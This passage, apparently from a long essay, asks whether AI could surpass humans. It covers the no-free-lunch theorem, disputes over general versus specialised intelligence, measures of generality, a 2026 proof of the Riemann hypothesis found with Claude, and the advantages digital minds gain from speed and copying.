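Suppose two learners have to predict whether the sun will rise on Wednesday, knowing only whether it rose on Monday and Tuesday. There are eight possible histories of the three days. One learner predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and the other predicts the opposite.

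| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight histories. No other learner could do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, two histories remain possible and they differ only on Wednesday. Any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The same reasoning works for any number of days, so if all histories are equally likely, every learner is right half the time about what it has not seen.

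The weak point is the assumption that all histories are equally likely. If they were, a million sunrises would be no evidence about the next one. The real world has regularities, and a learner that expects them does much better than chance.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this reply precise. Data with a pattern can be compressed, meaning that a program shorter than the data can reproduce it. A long string of yes-or-no labels picked at random has at most about a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more. Yet for most of the real datasets they tested, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels to well below their original size.

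Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner built for one domain could work in another. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables looked nothing like natural images, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new examples. In a separate test, even untrained language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones. They conclude that different real-world problems share a good deal of structure, which one learner can exploit.

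Another of their experiments addresses the idea that an expert must choose a suitable method for each problem. A program can try many methods, test each on held-back data and keep the best. The whole program is then a single learner, and they found that the penalty for making the choice was small.

Legg and Hutter answered the theorem in a similar way. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so a result about equally likely environments does not apply to it. They accepted that some other theorem might limit what practical agents can score, but knew of none.

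The theorem does not favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible worlds, a system specialised for proteins also does no better than chance. Its advantage comes from assumptions that suit proteins in our world, and a general learner can benefit from assumptions that suit our world as a whole.

Goldfeder and colleagues present their finite-energy argument as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument is stronger, but its strength depends on how much tasks have in common. Suppose ten subjects each take 100 hours to learn, but 60 of those hours cover the same basics. Ten specialists would need 1,000 hours between them, while one generalist could learn all ten subjects in 460. A specialist who spent 460 hours on one subject would probably still know it better than the generalist.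 Limited resources therefore make it hard to be the best at everything, but they don't prevent one system from being good at many things.

### Hassabis and LeCun on "general" and "universal"

LeCun had already started a public argument about this in December 2025, when he said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and human generality "simply an illusion" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

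Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its basic design could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind chatbots come close to this. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he finds it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

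Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general, even in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain can carry out every computation. Even if it could, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The objection is right that an ability that would need unlimited time is poor evidence of what people can do in a lifetime. The same gap between universality and efficiency weakens Deutsch's argument. But the objection's standard, performance on all possible problems, is too strict to be useful, because every finite system is almost equally narrow by that measure. Deep Blue and a human being would both score close to zero, although Deep Blue can only play chess and a human can learn chemistry, law and chess.

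They also object that it is circular to define generality by human abilities and then treat people as the model of it. This objection, like the similar one in *The Relativity of AGI*, counts against definitions that mention people, but not against one based on how broadly a system can learn. People are quite general by that standard, and a machine could be more so.

### Superhuman ability without the word "general"

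Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills. It would not need to have all the skills at once, and it might consist of many specialised parts.

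This is close to superintelligence, because a system that could quickly learn to beat people at anything they do would far exceed them across virtually all domains once it had learned. The paper therefore objects more to the word "general" than to the prospect of superhuman machines. It does not say when such a system might arrive, and LeCun has called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional".

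They are sceptical partly because current chatbots produce their output one piece at a time, which they argue lets errors build up as the output gets longer. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of a permanent error, a 1,000-step answer would have about a one in 23,000 chance of being entirely correct. But a system that notices and fixes its mistakes can avoid this problem. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would have been practically impossible if every early mistake had been permanent.

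The objection from specialisation does succeed against some claims. It shows that no learner can be best at every possible task, and it gives good reason to doubt that one system with a fixed budget would beat every specialist at its own job. It also supports the view that general intelligence is a collection of narrow methods, in which case the move from AGI to superintelligence would be slower.

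But the objection strengthens the claim that machines can surpass people. If human abilities are a collection of adaptations to life on the savannah, there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit of what is possible, and in chess they are far below it. A general system could also use specialised systems as tools, as a biologist uses AlphaFold. AI research is itself a specialism, and a machine that was superhuman only at that could help to build the systems that covered the others.

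### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a route to superintelligence that relies on specialised systems. He objects that most writers imagine a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He thinks this picture comes from idealised models of human decision-making and does not fit the way AI is developing. Researchers develop AI systems that perform tasks for people, and Drexler expects this to continue until AI can do virtually every task.

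Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Translating a document or diagnosing an illness would be examples. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in AGI. The collection of services covers everything, so no single service has to be general.

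AI systems that specialise in research and development would create new services. If a hospital needed a test for a rare disease, one service might gather the data, another design a model and a third check the results. Such services could also improve the research services themselves. Shah's (2019) summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* describes how this could lead to an intelligence explosion before anybody had built an AGI agent. Drexler does not rule out agents, but regards them as one kind of product and not as "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum, *Comprehensive AI services*).

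If Drexler is right, the objection from specialisation gives little reason to think people won't be overtaken, because narrow systems could together surpass them. But his proposal still needs some generality. Something has to work out which services a new problem requires and combine their results, which is difficult without a broad understanding of the problem. A collection that can produce a new service for almost any task is also, as a whole, a general learner.

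AI development since 2019 has only partly followed Drexler's picture. Developers have increasingly replaced separate specialised systems with broad models that they can adapt to many tasks. But these models often call on specialised tools, and companies sell the models as services.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question the idea of a scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, so a single score has to weight each one, and they think any weighting is arbitrary.

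An invented example shows why this matters. The machine below is better than the person at mathematics and worse at everything else.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Conversation | Average, equal weights | Average, mathematics counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| Person | 50 | 80 | 70 | 66.7 | 62.5 |

Whether the person or the machine is more intelligent depends on which of the two averages is used. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem, because its weights depend on the choice of programming language.

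Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and weaknesses in ways we don't expect. They discuss image-recognition systems that mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such systems respond consistently to image features that are invisible to us, though some critics conclude from the errors that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also warn against inferring broad ability from a high score on one test, such as an IQ test.

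If intelligence has no single scale, it is unclear what people mean when they say it will grow exponentially. Forecasters can instead choose something measurable, such as the cost of completing a particular task, but they then have to show that it matters for other abilities.

The argument has less effect on the definition of superintelligence. If the machine in the example scored 90, 85 and 75, it would be ahead of the person whatever the weights. A system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain is superior in this way, so we can recognise it without a single scale.

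Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will reach that point. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different basic design. A difference in design is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but it doesn't show that any particular ability will stay below the human level. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain but is better than people at every kind of sum it can do.

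### Measuring generality and capability separately

Researchers can test whether greater ability comes at the expense of generality by measuring the two separately. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues devised a way to do this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (*Scientific Reports*, 2021). They first give each task a difficulty, such as the number of items to remember, then calculate the proportion of tasks an agent can solve at each difficulty.

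Capability is the area under the resulting curve. Generality depends on how the agent's successes are distributed across levels of difficulty. An agent is perfectly general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), measures the departure from this pattern, where Ψ is the capability and M is the area under the curve after each point is multiplied by its difficulty. Generality is 1/S. The researchers also convert it to a scale from −1 to +1 to compare different tests.

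Three imaginary agents show how this works. They all have the same capability, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The researchers applied the method to people, other animals and AI systems. They were looking for a version of what psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns, in which more capable agents would be less general. That would appear as a clearly negative correlation. These are six of their results:

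| Test | Who or what took it | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter sequences | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

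Of the thirteen correlations the researchers calculated, nine were between −0.2 and 0.2. Only the flower test gave a clearly negative correlation, and it became slightly positive when they measured difficulty another way. They acknowledge that the very high figure for recognising objects may result from the test's narrow range of difficulties.

The letter test shows the difference between capability and generality most clearly. Test-takers had to continue or complete sequences such as a, d, g, j. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable and solved some difficult sequences. But they failed on easy ones that followed another kind of pattern, so they were less general than most of the people who took the test.

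These results count against a simple trade-off between capability and generality, but they do not settle the dispute about specialists. Most of the tests used only one type of problem. Someone who solved every maze up to a certain difficulty would get a perfect score for generality, even if they could do nothing else. The study did not test whether a system that predicts protein structures gets worse at it when it also learns to do household chores. It also predates today's large models.

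The study helps explain why limited resources can favour either generalists or specialists. Suppose an easy task takes 1 unit of effort to master, a hard one takes 6, and an agent has 12 units. It can master twelve easy tasks from many fields or two hard ones. If every task is equally common and brings the same reward, the agent should choose the easy tasks and become a generalist. If a hard task is worth more than six easy ones, as predicting the shapes of proteins may well be, the agent should specialise. According to the study, uncertainty about which tasks will come up strengthens the case for covering the easy ones.

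## What recent AI systems show about new abstractions

If the threshold view is right, an AI system below the threshold should only recombine concepts that people already have, while one above it should form its own concepts and soon become far more capable at everything. By late 2026, AI systems had done enough in mathematics to test some of these predictions.

### What the threshold view predicts

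In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis pictures a language model as a tree of problem-solving modules. A module near the bottom stores the value of a variable. A higher one solves equations, and one above that handles mathematical reasoning in general, with blanks that the model fills in to suit the problem. The tree is so large that it contains nearly every abstraction people have come up with. But only training can add a module, so a model in use can work only with the ones it has.

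Ruthenis concludes from this that an AI research assistant will either be an AGI or contribute nothing new. He also rules out a machine that is superhuman only in a safe subject such as mathematics. He thinks a system that couldn't invent new fields of mathematics would be of little use, and that one that could would have the basic machinery for every other subject, because each field studies objects that behave in their own way.

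He expects the change to look abrupt from outside. Training would assemble the parts of a general planner gradually, with little visible effect, and the system's abilities would increase sharply once the parts began to work together. Researchers have seen small versions of this, called "grokking", in which a network suddenly masters a task after a long period of apparently poor progress.

Ruthenis would be convinced that a system was generally intelligent if it invented a new field of science on request. He admits that this sets the bar too high, because only a strongly superintelligent system could do it. Almost every human would also fail, so failure would be weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

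### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit of the count, which for a million is 1,000.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and the parts the theorems depend on through a second, independently written checker. Neither checker found an error.

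Alpöge chose the strategy. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes starting from two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and looking for a similar situation in the real problem. Alpöge also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ended up in a branch of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered, so Claude did much of the technical work there.

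One step shows how the two worked together. Mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis long before for number systems built from polynomials, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument for it. His method puts an upper limit on the number of points in a set by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, or at most 100 if each zero counts ten times because the polynomial is especially flat there. Mathematicians call this count the zero's multiplicity and test for it by differentiating. Nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers, which have no derivatives in the ordinary sense.

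Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed making the number of links in the chain about the square root of the largest number in the sum, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand links. Alpöge thought this suggestion was the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

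Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says Claude could not have done it alone, and takes the need for an exceptionally talented guide as evidence that AGI has not arrived. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, also concludes that the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, but describes this as unusual among recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter issue about AI and science, summarizes *Quanta*'s reporting that OpenAI announced 377 results in October 2026 and that most of them came from a single prompt.

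Claude's need for a guide is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. Most mathematicians are generally intelligent, yet they could not have proved the hypothesis even with Alpöge's guidance. The important question for the threshold view is whether Claude contributed new concepts or only skill in using old ones.

### New concepts or new combinations

The known ingredients of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis are old. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The first of these steps shows that a zero of the Riemann zeta function in the wrong place would contradict the estimate, and the second uses a known symmetry to put all the relevant zeros on the line where Riemann expected them. The tools for the hard estimate include theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds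 of a kind that comes from Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists were already using.

First reactions give the same impression. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in the argument, and that Terence Tao, on a first look, saw much of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking different areas of mathematics. Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in it.

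But these judgements are about a proof that nobody yet understands. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the computer check was the only reason to take it seriously.

Both attempts at a readable version of the proof are incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Both gaps are in the hard estimate, where a new concept would most likely be, so it is too early to say that the proof contains no new concepts.

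An earlier result is better evidence because experts have had more time to examine it. OpenAI's 377 results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows larger errors in the count of primes. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed none, and that it revealed hidden connections between existing concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

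At least one expert disagrees. Before the full proof, a research version of Claude made progress on the equation behind the hypothesis, as an unintended by-product of Anthropic's request about the hypothesis itself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic describes the result more modestly, as a sign that AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

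The threshold view may draw too sharp a distinction between a new concept and a new combination of old ones. Theta lifts and multiplicity were both old concepts, but using a thousand theta lifts in place of multiplicity was new. If other mathematicians find the method useful, they will probably name it, and students will learn it as a concept. Ruthenis could still say that the combination was somewhere in the model's tree all along, but that may also be true of all of number theory.

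The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different doubt in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given people no insight. This is mainly a claim about what counts as a proof, but it also bears on abstraction, because a good abstraction makes an argument shorter. Five days after the announcement, there was already a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Evidently, a better choice of route or concepts could remove a great deal of the original.

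### Discovery by search

Some AI systems make discoveries by combining a language model with search. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best become starting points for the next round. Genewein and colleagues report that such systems have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms that go beyond their training data. AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers).

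This complicates Ruthenis's account, because a model that can't form lasting new concepts may be part of a larger system that can. The tree of modules inside the language model doesn't change, but the search keeps whatever works, so later proposals can build on earlier discoveries. However, the method needs a reliable way to score each attempt, and a faster algorithm is much easier to score than a new scientific concept.

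### Where the same kinds of system fall short

Systems that prove famous theorems still have basic weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues count reliable reasoning and continual learning among the large open problems. A model can work with a new idea while the idea is in its context, the text it can take into account at once, but it does not retain the idea after that. This matters for the threshold view because a system that loses its new concepts cannot build on them for long. Written notes can make up for some of the loss, as they do for people. Genewein and colleagues also mention hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, but say that newer models have improved.

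Skill in mathematics does not guarantee good judgement about it. Mowshowitz describes how Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent, and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not taking the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist. People misjudged the date too, so the forecast is weak evidence that Claude lacks a general ability, but Claude's confidence was unjustified.

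Marcus attributes much of the success in mathematics to automatic checking. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was amazing but did not lead to much outside chess. The newer systems are less narrow than this comparison suggests, since AI has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them, as Genewein and colleagues mention. But computers can test much of that work too, so it doesn't refute Marcus's larger point about automatic checking.

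Puzzles with unfamiliar rules are meant to separate learning from knowledge more directly. In the ARC-AGI series, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Memorised facts help little. But AlexNot, the program-searching system of Case and Danger, solves some of these puzzles without anything like general intelligence. The puzzles are also independent, so a solver never has to build on a concept it formed in an earlier one. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether a system can keep forming abstractions that build on its own earlier ones, which is the ability the threshold view is about.

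### The Abstraction Barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related explanation for uneven results, the "Abstraction Barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. AI systems learn mainly from text written by people, who had already turned the world into concepts before writing about it. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect symbols to physical reality.

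The report describes a thought experiment in which engineers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contains only science from before Newton. According to the report, the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People extracted those concepts slowly from observation, by proposing ideas and testing them.

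On this view, rapid progress on benchmarks shows that AI is mastering what people already know how to describe and check, and AI may not surpass human reasoning as quickly as it is catching up to it. Confirming a new concept would also require experiments, which can go no faster than the chemical or biological processes involved. According to the report, this barrier would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. Systems that learn by interacting with the world might overcome it. Even if no single system could, a large enough group of systems might far exceed people through speed and numbers.

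The thought experiment is a weaker objection than it seems, because no person in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Getting there took more than two centuries, many people and many measurements. A fairer test is whether the model could take the next step, for example from the geometry and astronomy of 1650 to something like calculus. This test is possible in principle, but too little text from the period may survive to train a modern model.

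The proofs in number theory are a poor test of the barrier's moderate form, which concerns concepts that come from sensory data, because mathematicians don't need such data. They are a better test of the strong form, which holds that computation alone cannot produce a basic new concept. If the hard estimate in the Riemann proof turns out to contain a basic new concept that came from Claude, that would be serious evidence against the strong form, at least for mathematics.

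There is also some evidence that networks form their own concepts from raw data. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found image features that help a network sort pictures but that people had no words for. Nobody has shown that a network can reason with these features as a physicist reasons with "force", so they don't refute the barrier. They do make it harder to believe that the first step is impossible without experience.

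Lerchner and Ruthenis both doubt that language models form new abstractions, but for different reasons. Ruthenis thinks the models lack a planning algorithm, which implies a sudden leap when somebody supplies one. Lerchner thinks they lack contact with the world, which implies slower progress, limited by the speed of experiments.

### Three ways to read the evidence

One possibility is that AI systems have already crossed the threshold of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues thought in early 2026 that language models had, and the discoveries since then make that easier to believe. But Ruthenis expected a jump in ability after the crossing, with at most a short weak period before it, and the systems of 2026 have not made that jump. They still have trouble with reliable reasoning and continual learning. If they have crossed the threshold, either they did so very recently or Ruthenis was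 wrong about what follows.

A defender of the theory could say the weak period lasts longer, but without a limit on its length, the theory would fit any observation. A similar problem arises if the threshold is so low that neural networks had crossed it by about 1995, a possibility cfoster0 raises. The threshold would then exist, but it wouldn't help us predict when machines will surpass people.

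Alternatively, the systems may still be below the threshold, and discovery may not require crossing it. The quasi-Riemann proof supports this reading. The threshold could then still exist, but it would lose the importance Ruthenis gave it, since he said that systems below it would contribute nothing new. If such a system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it may also do other things he reserved for AGI, including AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can be tested, and he thinks that includes making better AI. If he is right, machines could surpass people without the kind of general planner Ruthenis describes.

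The remaining possibility is that there is no threshold and many abilities improve at different speeds. This fits the order of events in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, and the company followed with ten results in August and hundreds in October. Alpöge and Claude's proof came in November. Progress was extremely fast, but each stage looks like a stronger version of the one before. Progress was fastest where computers can check the answers.

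The proof still surprised people who followed the subject. Mowshowitz notes that in July the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution in the 2040s, and that shortly before the announcement it predicted 2035. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) describes the proof as the moment when AI overtook people at arguably their hardest mental work. The surprise is evidence about the forecasters, but it does not show that anything inside the systems changed suddenly.

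Of the three readings, the one with no threshold requires the fewest extra assumptions. It predicts uneven abilities and steady improvement, and it doesn't require an explanation for why a jump hasn't happened yet. The evidence is also consistent with a threshold that current systems have not reached, but that threshold would have to be for an ability narrower than making discoveries, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Alpöge and Claude, for example, answered a question that Riemann had posed.

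### Observations that would decide between them

The readings differ most clearly about what happens next:

| What to observe | Threshold crossed | Threshold not crossed | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many new concepts a model can build on top of one another | No fixed limit already | A few, until a sudden rise | More with each generation |
| Subjects where computers can't check the answers | Catch up soon, and together | Lag until the crossing | Catch up gradually, at different times |
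| What experts eventually find in the Riemann proof | Concepts nobody had before | Old concepts in a new combination | Either |

Ruthenis's own proposal would measure the number of concepts by leading a model through an obscure branch of mathematics it has never seen. Researchers could run the test on several generations of models and record how many steps each one completes before it can no longer follow. Results of 3, 5, 8 and 13 steps would suggest gradual improvement, while 3, 3, 4 and then more than 100 would suggest a threshold. Famous proofs wouldn't work for this test, because a finished proof doesn't show which concepts the model already had from its training.

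Experts would have to grade the models' work in subjects without automatic checks. If scores for research judgement, business planning and experimental design all rose steeply within a few months, without special training for each, that would be the jump Ruthenis predicted, whereas Marcus expects these scores to lag.

The last row depends on mathematicians digesting the proof of the hard estimate. Tao has argued that the profession should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for digesting the proof, until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Once mathematicians have digested the proof of the estimate, they should be able to say whether it contains an idea that number theorists lacked. Finding out whose idea it was may take longer, since Alpöge and Claude worked on it together.

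A sudden rise in the number of steps would not by itself show that a model has a new planning algorithm, because a small improvement at each step can have the same effect. In the comparison with a geometric series, raising the average number of further ideas each idea leads to from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the chain from ten ideas to a hundred, although the model is only a tenth better at each step. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to look inside the models and see whether the later one works differently or does the same thing slightly better.

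## Surpassing humans through speed, copies and memory

Machines could surpass people without having ideas that a person couldn't have, and without improving their own design. If engineers built a system that thinks about as well as an ordinary person, they could run it faster, make many copies, give it more memory and let the copies pool what they learn. If Deutsch is right, speed and memory are the only advantages that better hardware can give a mind, including a machine's.

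This argument assumes less than the others because it requires only more of what engineers would already have. The doubtful step is the assumption that a great deal of ordinary thinking would produce extraordinary results.

### Six advantages of digital minds

An AI system is a program, so any sufficiently powerful computer can run it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that follow from this, all of which grow as computers improve.

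| Advantage | What limits it in people | What extends it in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | We read a few hundred words a minute | Faster data connections (current models take in several books in seconds) |
| Speed of thought | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Faster chips, or more chips working in parallel |
| Memory | We can keep only a handful of things in mind, and we forget most of what we read | More storage (current models have memorised large parts of the internet) |
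| Freedom to change hardware | A mind cannot leave its brain | Moving the program to a better computer, perhaps while it runs |
| Exact copying | A new expert needs 20 years or more of growing up and studying | Copying the program together with everything it has learned |
| Sharing experience | We have to put what we know into words, and others have to learn it | Exchanging recordings of work, or the changes that training made to each copy |

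Copying would let the supply of expertise rise and fall quickly with demand. A company with one AI system that was good at tax law could have a thousand within hours, if it had enough computers, and could switch most of them off after the tax deadline without losing any expertise.

Copying would also pass on skills that people find hard to teach. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute points out that foreign delegations had to visit Henry Ford's factories because the crucial know-how was in shop-floor routines, not in blueprints. An AI system that had learned to run such a factory could pass on its know-how without putting it into words. But the system would first have to learn these skills, and Frey doubts that companies could record enough of what their workers know, partly because of privacy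 law.

Sharing experience could matter even more. If 1,000 identical copies each worked for a day and pooled what they learned, every one of them could start the next morning with nearly three years of experience. This depends on progress in continual learning, which is still an open problem. Learning from recordings can also go wrong when they omit the reasons for a decision, just as a trainee who sees a doctor's prescriptions but not the test results behind them may learn the wrong lesson.

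Digital minds have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy, and the brain needs only about 20 watts. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for human thought. Because people can say so little at a time, they have to compress what they know into general ideas, whereas a machine that can transmit everything may never need to. Models seem to learn many of these ideas from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

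### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform anything that exists today.
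- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

Engineers can fairly directly use extra computing power to run a human-level system faster or to run more copies of it, so more computing power leads most naturally to speed and collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence requires a better design or better training. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, but that would involve AI improving AI.

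Speed and numbers help with different kinds of work. A collective does best when a problem divides into parts that its members can solve and check separately. A fast mind can also get through a long argument in which every step depends on the one before, where extra minds would have to wait for the earlier steps to be finished.

### From 1,000 copies to 100 million

If a company can run 1,000 copies of a human-level system today, and that number grows tenfold each year, it will be able to run 100 million in five years (1,000 × 10⁵). Each copy could also work around the clock, more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

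The tenfold figure is Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the annual growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm does the same work with a third of the computing, its owner is as well off as if they had three times as many chips. The estimate multiplies three trends:

- Hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
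- Spending. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.
- Algorithms. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Researchers measured this by tracking how much computing it takes to match a well-known image-recognition network from 2012.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be much higher or lower. Over five years, modest differences in the rate become enormous:

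| Assumption | Growth per year | 1,000 copies become |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 1.8 million |
| Rounded estimate | 10 times | 100 million |
| Estimate without rounding | 11.25 times | 180 million |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year, not 3 | 22.5 times | 5.8 billion |

The sixfold rate for algorithms comes from a more recent study that Genewein and colleagues cite. Spending growth looks the least likely of the three trends to last. At 2.5 times a year, spending would grow almost a hundredfold in five years, so a company that spent $10 billion this year would have to spend nearly $1 trillion a year by then.

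Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without growth in spending, the cost of running today's systems would fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

These figures depend on companies using the extra computing to run more copies of the same system. There would be fewer copies if companies preferred larger systems that cost more to run, or needed the chips for research, and either may happen.

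Improving a model takes much more computing than running more copies of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher Toby Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing. If computing grew tenfold a year, that increase would take six years. The same increase could instead run a million times as many copies of the existing model. Ord's comparison leaves out improvements in algorithms, and halving the error may be very valuable, but it explains why the argument that AI could surpass humans through sheer numbers is attractive.

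### A million average researchers

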